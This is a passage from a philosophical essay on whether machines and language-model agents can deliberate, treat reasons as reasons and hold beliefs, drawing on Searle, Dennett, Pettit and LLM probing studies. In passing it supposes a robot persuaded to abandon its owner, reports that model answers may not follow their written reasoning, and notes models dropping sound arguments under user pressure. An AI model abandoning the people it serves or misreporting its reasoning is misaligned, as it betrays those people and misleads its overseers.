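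He was right that the systems reply gives no reason to think the system understands anything. But his answer assumes that if the clerk does not know about the offers, nothing made up of her activity does either. David Cole tested this assumption by imagining that each neuron in his brain was conscious. The neurons might find it absurd that together they produced someone who understood English, since none of them did, but they would be wrong. List makes a similar point about free will, quoting Dennett's remark that people consist entirely of mindless cells. The Chinese room shows that one can carry out the steps of a deliberation without deliberating, but not that the steps together never amount to a deliberation.

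Others replied that Searle's program lacked a body, and that a computer in a robot with a camera and legs would understand what its symbols stand for. In response, Searle imagined himself in the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he knows none of this. A clerk in his position inside the delivery robot, which can take the lift or the stairs, would send it up the stairs without having considered either route. Searle added that anyone who gives this reply concedes that meaning takes more than manipulating symbols.

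That concession is a problem only for those who thought a program was enough. The robot's connections with the building make a difference to its deliberation, whatever the clerk knows. If its map shows stairs where builders have put up a wall, the robot will run into trouble even if nobody reads the map. So the map seems to be wrong about the building, not just wrong according to a user.

### Derived meaning

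Dennett argued that a machine's mistakes depend on its users, but that this does not set machines apart from people. His simplest case, in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), is an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, the device goes into a state that means, roughly, "this is a US quarter". When a metal slug puts it into the same state, the device has made a mistake.

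Panama once issued quarter-balboas, struck in American mints from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish the two. In the United States, a machine that accepts a quarter-balboa has made a mistake. If a drinks company moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. The state it enters when it accepts a coin has only derived meaning, which depends on what people use the machine for.

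Searle would accept this description of the coin device. Fodor also accepted it, and told Dennett that Searle was right about artefacts of that sort. But both held that human thoughts have original meaning, which does not come from anyone else's use or interpretation.

Dennett then described a much more capable machine. Someone who wants to see the 25th century has herself put into hibernation inside a giant robot, which must keep her alive until 2401. Since she will be unconscious, the robot has to find its own energy, foresee dangers and work out when to cooperate with other robots. It forms its own plans, some of which may take a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon her. On the view that artefacts have only derived meaning, the robot behaves as if it makes decisions but never really does.

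But Dennett argued that people are in much the same position. He drew on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines, shaped by natural selection to preserve their genes. If the robot's plans have only derived meaning because it was built to preserve its owner, human plans have only derived meaning too. So if people can decide, derived meaning must be enough for deciding.

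Dennett himself raised the obvious difficulty that the robot's owner had something in mind when she built it, whereas genes and natural selection have nothing in mind. He replied that selection can still favour a design for a reason, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the sound they make. This is true, but it stretches the word "derived". If a symbol's derived meaning comes from someone else using or interpreting it, natural selection cannot confer it, because no one is doing the selecting.

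Even without the word, the contrast between people and machines remains doubtful. If a mindless process gave human thoughts their original meaning, another might do the same for a machine. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who otherwise sided with Searle, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original meaning by learning from its surroundings, though it could not have any when first switched on. On this view the coin device would have no original meaning, but a chess network that learned by training might. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the period when a state acquires its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and that any such line would be arbitrary.

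Dennett held that when two interpretations of a state fit its function equally well, no further fact settles which is right, even for human thoughts. Suppose someone wakes up on a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species, and considers buying one. For Dennett, there may be no answer to whether he is thinking of buying a horse. Searle and Fodor found this incredible. The lack of an answer might not matter much to the purchase, though, since the buyer would compare the animals' prices and tempers in the same way whatever he was thinking of.

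### A chess move, a route and an email

How much the options must mean to a machine for it to deliberate may depend on what the options are. In chess, the rules determine almost everything about a move. A piece is a knight because it moves as a knight does, whatever its material or shape. A program whose internal record of the position changes exactly as the rules allow therefore represents most of what there is to represent about chess, though not that it is a game or that people enjoy it.

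Even so, structure alone does not settle what the program's states are about. Consider a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Now arrange the numbers like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the magic square adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers in it does. The number game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses, and one program could play both. Nothing inside the program would determine whether it was considering the middle square or the number 5. But it would look ahead equally well, because each option has the same consequences in both games. For choices of this kind, it is hard to see what the missing meaning would add to the program's comparison of its options.

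Structure alone doesn't tie the delivery robot's route to a particular building, because two buildings could have the same floor plan. The robot's map represents one building rather than the other because the robot updates it with sensor readings from that building and uses it to move around there. The company that owns the robot still decides what the trips are for, much as the drinks company decided which coins to accept, but whether the robot reaches the next floor depends on the stairs.

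The language model's case is harder. Suppose an agent built on one plans to email a supplier to ask for a refund. Its email tool connects the plan with the world, because using it will send a message to someone. But the model learned the word "supplier" mostly from texts that people had written. That may not make the word's meaning derived, since people borrow meanings in this way too. Someone who has never seen an elm and could not recognise one can still wonder whether to plant one, because other people use the word for elms. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen argue on similar grounds that language models' words can refer to things.

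Even if the word refers to the supplier, the model may not be using it to consider a possible future. To deliberate about the email, the model needs something that works like a belief, so that it can distinguish a refund that has arrived from one the email might bring. If it learns that the supplier has already paid, for example, it should drop the plan.

### Looking for beliefs inside language models

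A language model might keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in reply to sceptics, who often argue that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. They say this argument confuses what the model is trained to do with how it does it. Similarly, evolution selects for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things as a by-product.

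Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: where one would expect the model to know the answer, the state is mostly right.
- Coherence: the state is consistent across logically related sentences and across different wordings of the same claim.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
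- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Tests so far have given mixed results. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity. The probes did well, but the statements included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes may have been detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "capital of France" do with or without the "not".

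Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find beliefs without telling the probe which statements were true. They looked mainly for a coherent feature, one that gives a statement *s* and its negation probabilities that add up to one:

*p*(*s*) + *p*(not *s*) = 1.

This has the advantage of working for statements that nobody can check, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But too many features satisfy the equation. If *p* measures truth, then *q* = 1 − *p* measures falsehood, and

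*q*(*s*) + *q*(not *s*) = 2 − (*p*(*s*) + *p*(not *s*)) = 1,

so falsehood passes just as easily. A feature that tracked what most Westerners believe could also come close. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, this method also broke down when they rephrased sentences using negation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) found better evidence for use. They identified a direction in a model's internal activity that seemed to separate true statements from false ones. When they shifted the activity along that direction while asking the model whether a statement was true, it tended to treat true statements as false and false ones as true. The evidence for uniformity was weaker, since the direction differed even between positive and negated statements about cities.

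These experiments concern settled facts, but a deliberator also needs beliefs about what would happen if it took each option. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test that comes closer to detecting such beliefs, though only as an illustration. A model is told that it is raining and that someone who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which gives some protection, that is evidence that its first recommendation depended on a belief about umbrellas. If it recommends the apple, the experimenter has probably just damaged the model.

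One of their reasons for looking inside models is now weaker. In 2024 they wrote that language models did no long-term planning, so the models' behaviour gave little evidence. Agents now carry out plans over many steps, and a tester can put a false report of a refund in an agent's files and see whether it still sends the email. That would show whether the agent responds to the information, but a simple rule such as "no email if the file contains the word *refunded*" could also stop the email. The tester would also need to try reports that say "not yet refunded" and reports that describe a refund without using the word.

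If Searle is right, a model could pass all these tests and still have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what role a state plays and how well it tracks the truth, but they deliberately set aside Searle's question of how it comes to refer to anything. Engineers could still use such states to predict or change which plan an agent carries out, but only the people reading the plan would understand the refund as a possible outcome.

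If Searle is wrong, and a state's role, history and connections with the world can give it meaning, then we would have good reason to think that a model was considering its options if it passed the umbrella test for each of them, however people worded them. The results on negation would then matter a great deal, because a model whose internal state was the same for "the supplier has paid" and "the supplier has not paid" could not be weighing whether to ask for the money, however sensible its written plan looked.

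## Must a deliberator treat its reasons as reasons?

According to the fourth of the five denials, the agent that plans to email a supplier could pass every test for belief and still not be deliberating. The supplier sent the wrong part, and this leads the agent to write the email, but the agent may never have treated the mistake as a reason for writing it.

### Conforming to a rule and applying it

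Philip Pettit explains the difference with a robot in *Deliberation and Decision* (2010). Its designers built it so that whenever it believes that *p* and that if *p* then *q*, it comes to believe that *q*. If it believes that the lift is full, and that if the lift is full the stairs are faster, it will come to believe that the stairs are faster. The robot conforms to the logical rule modus ponens, but it need not *apply* the rule, because it can form the third belief without any thought, such as "so" or "therefore", about how it connects to the first two.

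In a later lecture, *Minds that speak control their thought by reasoning*, Pettit calls this "robotic rationality" and illustrates the alternative with an old riddle. A man with no brothers or sisters points to someone and says, "that man's father is my father's son". Who is it? A listener might blurt out "his son" and be right. A listener who reasons works out that the speaker's father has only one son, the speaker, who must therefore be that man's father. She reaches the same answer, but she also forms what Pettit calls a linking belief, a belief about how the premises lead to it. The linking belief is general, so it helps with new cases. If the man had said "that man's *son* is my father's son", she could work out that he was pointing to his father, while someone who had only learned the answer to the riddle would say "his son" again.

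Pettit thinks that choices can be robotic in the same way. The navigation program prefers route A because A is quicker on average, but it doesn't have to register that being quicker counts in A's favour. Expected-utility theory requires an agent's preferences to fit its probabilities and utilities, but doesn't specify how the agent arrives at them. Economists often infer people's probabilities and utilities from their choices, whether or not those people have ever thought about them. Pettit concludes that decision theory neither includes deliberation nor rules it out. An agent may end up maximising expected utility whether it thinks carefully about the features of its options or never considers a feature as favouring anything.

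Pettit also suspects that creatures without language cannot deliberate. To form a linking belief, a thinker has to think about the premises themselves, and he thinks that sentences allow her to do this. She can use "the lift is full" to state a fact, and then ask whether it is really so and what follows from it. A dog waiting by the lift may believe that it is full, but it is unclear what the dog could use to examine that fact. A language model is better placed than a dog on this point because it can use sentences.

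### The taking condition

Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, makes a similar demand of inference in general. His main example in *What is inference?* (2012) is someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. The memory of the rain might also remind her that she left her umbrella on a train. In both cases one thought causes another, but only the first is an inference. Boghossian says this is because she *takes* her premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that, a requirement known as the taking condition.

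The taking condition is stricter than it may look. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, distinguish taking one thing to support another from merely treating it that way. To take the rain to support her conclusion, a reasoner has to represent it as supporting that conclusion. Pettit's robot treats its premises as supporting its conclusion, since it does just what would be appropriate if they did, but it need not represent them as doing so. The taking must also help explain why the reasoner draws the conclusion, so it is not enough for her to see the connection afterwards.

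Boghossian explicitly set practical reasoning aside, so applying his condition to deliberation extends it beyond the reasoning he discussed. The extended condition would require a deliberator to take some feature of an option to count in its favour, and to choose the option because of that.

One argument for the condition starts from the oddity of saying, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the exam, but horoscopes are no guide to exam results." If inferring involves taking the horoscope to support the conclusion, this speaker contradicts herself. McHugh and Way reply that a weaker principle explains the oddity just as well. Perhaps a person can infer without taking her premises to support her conclusion, as long as she doesn't take them *not* to support it. The robot satisfies that principle because it has no view either way.

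They also doubt that anyone could meet the full condition every time. Children seem to infer things before they have any concept of a reason. Suppose a detective infers from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it, and that she needs a rational belief that the prints support this conclusion. She can't observe a relation of support, so she presumably infers it from something more general, such as that people who leave prints on a weapon have usually used it. But that inference would need another taking belief. Wright (2012), in a reply to Boghossian, concluded that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for everything we ordinarily think we know by inference. Boghossian himself later observed that the rain inference seems to happen without any explicit taking state.

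Pettit's version is less vulnerable to these objections. On his account, a reasoner does not need the concept of a reason, and her linking belief can be about the particular case rather than an abstract rule. He even allows that reasoning may serve only as a backup in case something goes wrong.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, require even less. They hold that a transition between thoughts is an inference if the thoughts have a sentence-like structure and a rule built into the thinker's architecture responds to that structure. Having such a rule, they argue, is already an implicit kind of taking. On this account, Pettit's robot does infer that the stairs are faster, provided that its states are thoughts. The account applies more clearly to an old-fashioned theorem prover than to a language model, because programmers wrote modus ponens into the prover but wrote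 no such rule into the model.

That may be right about inference, but deliberation seems to require more, because a system that moves from a feature to an action by a built-in rule has not *considered* whether the feature matters. McHugh and Way leave room for this view, since they object only to the claim that every inference must meet the taking condition. They do not deny that some special, reflective kind of reasoning might require it, and deliberation is an obvious candidate.

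The condition also raises a practical difficulty. According to McHugh and Way, Boghossian argues that it shows inference to be primitive and unanalysable. If so, nobody could say what to look for inside a machine or another person to find out whether any taking occurs.

### Stepping back from an inclination

Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant think deliberation requires something closer to self-examination. Someone who receives a rude message may feel like replying rudely. She can act on the feeling, but she can also notice it and ask whether the message's rudeness is a good reason to be rude back. In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard argues that we face the problem of what to do because we can distance ourselves from our own mental activity in this way. We have to ask ourselves, "Is this desire really a reason to act?", and an inclination becomes a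 reason only if we can answer yes. Korsgaard thinks that other animals cannot ask this question. In *The Activity of Reason*, she describes a long tradition that identifies reason both with the mind's active power and with what sets human beings apart.

Korsgaard's agent asks whether what moves her *ought* to move her, which goes beyond Sloman's meta-management. A program can monitor its own thinking and still take for granted that its goal is worth pursuing.

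Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, distinguishes the capacity to deliberate about what to do and act on the result from the capacity to identify reasons and respond to them as reasons. He notes that many theorists think the two are closely connected, and infer that practical reasoning always involves seeking a justification. He explores two strategies for avoiding that conclusion. The example of someone planning a route through a museum seems to favour separating the two capacities. She compares the crowds, distances and paintings and settles on an order, without ever asking whether her liking for Vermeer is a reason to see the Vermeers. It would be strange to say that she had not deliberated. But she could have asked, and a Kantian may require only that she be able to ask.

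### Why the demand for reasons has to stop somewhere

Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 in which a tortoise accepts two premises:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But he declines to accept the conclusion:

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the tortoise to grant a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants it but still does not accept Z, because he wants to know why he should accept it given A, B and C. So Achilles needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and he is still writing down premises when the story ends.

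Pettit draws the usual moral, that a rule of reasoning cannot function as one more premise. If a reasoner adds modus ponens to her list of premises, she needs another belief or habit to take her from the longer list to the conclusion. At some point, she has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise.

Gilbert Ryle made a related argument about action in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the idea that acting intelligently means doing two things, first considering what to do and then doing it. Considering is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act had to be preceded by intelligent considering, that considering would have to be preceded by more of it, and nobody could ever start.

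In 2012, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder applied this kind of argument to deliberation itself. They point out that people deliberate voluntarily, and that people do voluntary things for reasons. The woman with two offers for her house stops to think because a lot of money is at stake, and she thinks about the first buyer's loan because it might fall through. If people could act for reasons only by deliberating, she would first have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about that, and so on. So there must be processes that let people respond to reasons without deliberation or voluntary control. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that once we admit such processes exist, we can see that they are everywhere, and that deliberation is a tool that sometimes makes them work better.

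Martin Seel, in *The Ability to Deliberate* (2009), holds nearly the opposite view, that only those who can deliberate have any reasons for what they believe and want. He can avoid the simple regress because he requires only the ability to deliberate. On his view, even someone who jumps to a conclusion can do so only because she is able to reflect. Arpaly and Schroeder also reject this sort of view. If her act is a response to a reason because she *could* have deliberated, we still need to explain what makes that possible deliberation a response to reasons. Answering that she could have deliberated about it too raises the same question again.

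These arguments refute the objection that a program cannot respond to reasons because it never considers the mechanical steps it takes. A person's reasoning also depends on steps she does not consider, and could not work without them.

Arpaly and Schroeder's arguments do not show that any machine responds to reasons. An automatic door also makes its transitions without considering them, and nobody thinks that it opens for a reason. Arpaly and Schroeder need an account of which unconsidered processes count as responding to reasons, and we could not determine whether a machine's processes do without one. Nor do the arguments show that deliberation can occur without taking anything to be a reason. They show that not every response to a reason can involve deliberation, but a deliberator may still have to ask sometimes whether a feature counts in favour of an option.

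If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, a machine must be able to respond to reasons before it can deliberate. Developers often get better results from a language model by having it write out considerations before it acts, but this cannot give the model the ability to respond to anything as a reason. If it moves from each sentence to the next by mere association, writing more sentences only adds more associations. A model that does respond to reasons as it writes could already do so before it wrote anything down.

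### When a language model writes "so I should"

Suppose the agent writes, "The part arrived a week late, so I should ask for a refund." Pettit's robot lacked this form of thought. The agent has stated a consideration, drawn a practical conclusion from it, and marked the connection with "so".

The word "so" is weak evidence by itself that an agent treats its reasons as reasons. People constantly write "so" between a reason and a conclusion, and a model trained on their writing will learn to do the same. The agent may produce both its working and its answer without deliberating, much as the listener blurted out the answer to the riddle.

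Pettit's test is whether there is a linking belief behind the word. Such a belief is general, so a tester can look for it by changing the case. The tester might ask the agent about a customer whose part also arrived a week late, but who had agreed to the delay. Someone who believed that lateness justified a refund would either defend that view or qualify it, perhaps by saying that only a broken promise about delivery counts. If the agent qualifies its view in this way, the tester can put a record of such an agreement in the agent's files. If the agent still asks for the refund and gives the same reason, it did not have the belief that its words expressed. An agent that reads the record and doesn't ask for the refund has passed a test that the robot would fail, because the robot had no view about its own step that it could be led to revise.

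Pettit adds a requirement about what makes it possible to follow a rule wrongly. Suppose someone sees a few examples of regular shapes and then sorts new ones. If the only standard is how she is disposed to sort them, then whatever seems regular to her is regular, and she can't make a mistake. Pettit suggests that she can be wrong because she assumes that she and other people are tracking the same property. When they disagree, they look for something that has misled one of them, such as a bad viewing angle. On this account, reasoning may depend on being open to correction by other reasoners.

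Language models learned to use "so" from an enormous number of people who correct each other, and they often recheck a step if a user disputes it. That is some of what Pettit describes, but he also wants disagreement to prompt a search for what went wrong. A model is following the user rather than the rule if it gives up a sound argument whenever the user objects and accepts it again when the user changes his mind.

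The taking condition also has a causal requirement. The agent must ask for the refund *because* it takes the delay to support asking for one. It might have been going to send the email anyway, as most customers in its training texts do, and have written a suitable reason along the way. The text alone doesn't show which happened, and there is evidence that a model's answer does not always depend on its written reasoning.

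The agent can also easily produce the Kantian question. It may write, "But is a week's delay really a good reason to ask for all the money back?" and decide to ask for a discount instead. If the question changed what the agent did, something like stepping back took place. It is less clear what the agent stepped back from, because Korsgaard's agent has a desire and asks whether to act on it, while this agent may have had only a first draft.

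### Do language models merely associate?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They hold that associations do not respond to reasons. Someone who vomited after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will feel sick when she smells it again. Telling her that the fish she ate had poison on it, and that lutefisk is harmless, will not help much. Only conditioning will change the association, either by having her smell lutefisk many times without getting ill (extinction) or by pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a transition between thoughts is probably associative if extinction and counterconditioning are the only ways to change it directly.

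They then go through the ways of changing a language model. Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Further training on ordinary text, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", will weaken the link, and they regard this as extinction. If a model stops producing replies such as "that's a stupid question" because human raters give them low scores, they count that as counterconditioning. Engineers can also make the model's choice of words more random by raising its temperature setting, but that is like putting an electrode in someone's brain, because it alters behaviour without revealing what kind of transition was there before.

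Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a model does not respond to reasons when a user corrects it in conversation. If a model calls Baltimore the capital of Texas and a user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model will usually correct itself, which looks like responding to a reason. But to act for a reason, they argue, one has to believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Conversation doesn't change the weights, so the model cannot have come to believe what the user said and cannot have acted for that reason.

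This argument depends heavily on the claim that beliefs must be in the weights. In their umbrella test, Herrmann and Levinstein looked for beliefs in the model's momentary internal activity, which changes during a conversation. If a state there tracks the truth and guides what the model does, it arguably counts as a belief even though it disappears when the conversation ends. A person with severe amnesia can take an umbrella because someone has told her that it is raining, even if she will forget this within ten minutes. The model also seems to do rather well by the lutefisk standard, because telling it the facts changes its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that learning from examples within a conversation does not look much like associative learning. Their argument seems to show that models don't *keep* the reasons people give them, which is a weaker conclusion.

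In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) approach the question by examining the computations inside a network. They use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular contents and those that work the same way whatever the content. Completing "curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the content, but modus ponens works equally well for lifts and for rain. Some networks learn computations that don't depend on content. In a 2025 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Wu and colleagues trained a network of the type used in language models on short symbolic programs. Given lines such as *a* = 7, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, it had to find the value of *c*. It began with shallow rules of thumb and ended with a general method for following the chain, whichever letters and numbers appeared.

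The evidence about models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. They can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world sometimes overrides it, so that they reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. People make the same mistake, so making it hardly shows that models do not reason at all.

Finding a general rule inside a network does not settle whether *the model* reasons with it. Gottlieb and colleagues note that a person's visual system does something like inference when it works out an object's distance, yet nobody thinks the person herself infers things whenever she opens her eyes. Millière and Buckner judge that the case for reasoning in language models remains "somewhat tenuous" on accounts such as Boghossian's, but that the evidence is increasingly suggestive on accounts that require only the right kind of computation.

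Some of the recent disagreement is about the word "reasoning". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what these networks compute, and describes a model as a kind of Markov kernel, roughly a rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next given the text so far. The description is accurate, but as with the chess computer, a system that follows a rule can still compare options. Floridi and colleagues (2025) argue that models generate text by association and only appear to infer the best explanation. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, hold that the models' success shows that many reasoning tasks never required the symbolic reasoning philosophers had in mind. One could accept much of Floridi's description and still agree with Kempt and Lavie that what the models do should be called reasoning.

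### Whose reasons are they?

The choice of definition matters less when the question is whether a model *acts* for reasons. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, considers software that explains the outputs of opaque models. Suppose it reports that a bank's model turned down a loan mainly because of the applicant's income. Graff thinks it would be a mistake to call the low income the model's reason, on either of the main views of what such reasons are. If reasons are causes or dispositions, then the model's internal states would have to amount to an attitude that the income *counts against* the loan, and it is unclear how they could. If giving someone's reasons means showing what made her decision look good from her own point of view, then the model would need recognisable beliefs and concerns.

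It is easy to argue that the loan model does not treat its reasons as reasons, since it never writes "so" and cannot answer when someone asks why income matters. A language model can do both, but Graff requires the answers to be accurate, so a fluent answer that the model made up afterwards would not meet his requirement. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff goes further and argues that no current or foreseeable AI system has moral reasons, because none shares our "form of life". This claim is hard to test, and a critic could fairly ask how much of a human life an agent has to share before the breaking of a promise can be a reason for that agent.

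Others prefer to measure what models can do. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* defines normative competence as the ability to "recognize, understand, and act on reasons", and argues that language models are closer to some aspects of it than most people believe. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a condition that researchers could test by experiment: a system is committed to a norm if it can adjust itself as needed to keep performing as well as its resources allow. This condition is closer to Sloman's self-monitoring than to Korsgaard's question, and an agent could meet it without ever asking whether the norm was a good one.

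The two sides may be talking about different abilities. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that machines can in principle respond to moral reasons but normally lack autonomy. The refund agent might recognise that a broken promise counts in favour of a refund, say why, and change its mind when the facts change, as a good clerk would. But the clerk could also decide that protecting the company's money was not worth the trouble, and it isn't obvious that the agent has anything to weigh against its instructions.

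## Must a deliberator have ends and concerns of its own?

The last of the five denials is that computers have no ends or concerns of their own. If that is right, the refund agent may have nothing to weigh against its instructions. Some people think this lack is why a machine cannot really consider a choice.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum gave this view its best-known form in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). At MIT in the 1960s, he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's words into questions. He learned from its users how easily people credit a computer with understanding. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his surprise at "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with the program.

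Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. He held that deciding is a computation, so it can in principle be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotions and other things that nobody can express as numbers. According to the Social Science Research Council's short summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, judgment can compare apples and oranges without first quantifying them.

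Suppose a woman wonders whether to move her father into a nursing home, where he would be safer but would lose his garden. On Weizenbaum's view, she doesn't need a formula for weighing his safety against his garden, because she draws on having been his child and having watched other people grow old. A computer has no such life to draw on, and Weizenbaum wrote that whatever intelligence it acquired would be "absolutely alien to any and all authentic human concerns".

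*Judging Computation* (Berry 2024) quotes another reason he gave for withholding the word "judgment" from computers, which is that a computer's verdict would be "a logical process which could have only one outcome". This adds little to his case, because the daughter's memories and affections may also leave only one choice she could live with, without turning her judgment into a calculation. His point about human life is better because it concerns what goes into the choice.

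Weizenbaum also claimed that people *ought not* to give certain decisions to computers, which is easy to confuse with the claim that computers cannot make them. In one passage he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and even, despite what he had written earlier, "psychiatric judgments". He accepted that some of these might be correct, but objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

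That objection still depends on what computers are like, so it would fail if a computer could have acceptable bases for its decisions. Weizenbaum had a second objection that would still hold. In 1972 he warned that when people defer to a computer, nobody is responsible for "what the machine says" any longer, and the people affected have no one to argue with. That could happen even if the machine had excellent judgment. When Pörksen asked him in a 1998 interview about predictions of superior machines, he replied that there was little point in debating whether they were technically feasible (Pörksen 2023, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*). One can therefore agree with Weizenbaum about keeping computers out of the courts and still think that computers deliberate.

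### Moor's draughts player

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued that how well a computer can decide is an empirical matter. He began by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". The narrow sense is only picking something, as when a person picks a card for a magic trick, while the broad sense includes first investigating and evaluating the options.

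His example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's program for playing draughts. Like a chess program, it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there. The score was a polynomial, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where each *f* measures some feature of the position and each *w* is the weight that the program gives to that feature. The program played many games, some of them against itself, and used the results to adjust the weights and try out new features. It started out playing badly and eventually beat a human champion. Moor thought it natural to describe this program as a decision maker. The polynomial did not count against it, he argued, since a person could choose moves with the same polynomial, only more slowly.

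Moor also considered the objection that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. He replied that people who argue this confuse the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Voters give a president the power to make certain decisions, and in a sense they use the president to make them, but the president is still a decision maker.

Moor proposed judging how well a computer decides by its record and the justifications it gives. The record is usually enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but the justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as in marking essays. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, had over 200 rules and could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

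Judges and psychiatrists also work under fuzzy standards, so Moor would test Weizenbaum's claim by examining the reasons a computer gave for its rulings. He could imagine it citing detailed precedents or even "a superb philosophical theory of justice". He also accused Weizenbaum of confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than any insider can, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating infections.

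Moor is right that Weizenbaum's argument does not show that a computer's reasons will necessarily be unacceptable, and language models now write legal justifications of the sort that Moor could only imagine. His example of the doctor is less convincing, because even a doctor who is a stranger to the community has been ill and afraid. Being able to reach an end is also different from having one. Samuel's program revised its own standards for a good position, but only to win more often, which was Samuel's goal rather than its own.

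Moor held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values ought to be. He argued that we judge everything else by these goals, so by definition there are no further goals by which to judge them. Taken strictly, this argument seems to imply that people cannot deliberate about their basic goals either.

### What would a good holiday be?

Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends seems to have the same consequence. In his example, a doctor deliberates about how to heal a patient, not about whether to do so. Two twentieth-century philosophers thought this account left out much of what people do when they deliberate.

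Aurel Kolnai, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), argued that people deliberate in the full sense when they have to weigh one end against another, and that working out how to reach a fixed end is closer to technical calculation. A doctor may have to weigh ends if a treatment would give a dying patient another month, most of it in pain. The doctor can't decide whether to offer it just by knowing that her end is to heal.

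David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), tried to defend Aristotle instead. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "the things towards the end", which can include parts of an end as well as its causes. A good dessert, for example, is part of a good dinner rather than a cause of it. Wiggins pointed out that we often have only a very vague description of what we want, such as an interesting holiday, and the difficulty is then to see what would count as getting it.

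Suppose Ines has ten days off in September and wants a good holiday. She assumes this means a rest, so she looks at beach hotels. Then she remembers that she was bored by the third day of last year's beach holiday, but still talks about the afternoon when rain drove her and her sister into a town where neither could read the bus timetable. Perhaps she wants her sister's company more than rest. A walking tour had also appealed to her, but her sister has a bad knee, and going without her now sounds lonely. Ines settles on a week with her sister in a port neither has visited.

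As she thought this over, her idea of what she was looking for changed, though she learned nothing new about beaches. She tested each version of the idea against her memories and against the holiday it would have led her to book. She could also have got it wrong, for instance by forgetting that she and her sister always quarrel by the fifth day.

A program with a fixed preference function has trouble following her. Suppose Ines rates two holidays out of ten:

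| Holiday | Rest | Novelty | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, alone | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Port, with her sister | 5 | 7 | 9 |

If the program gives rest a weight of 0.6, novelty 0.3 and company 0.1, the beach scores

0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.3,

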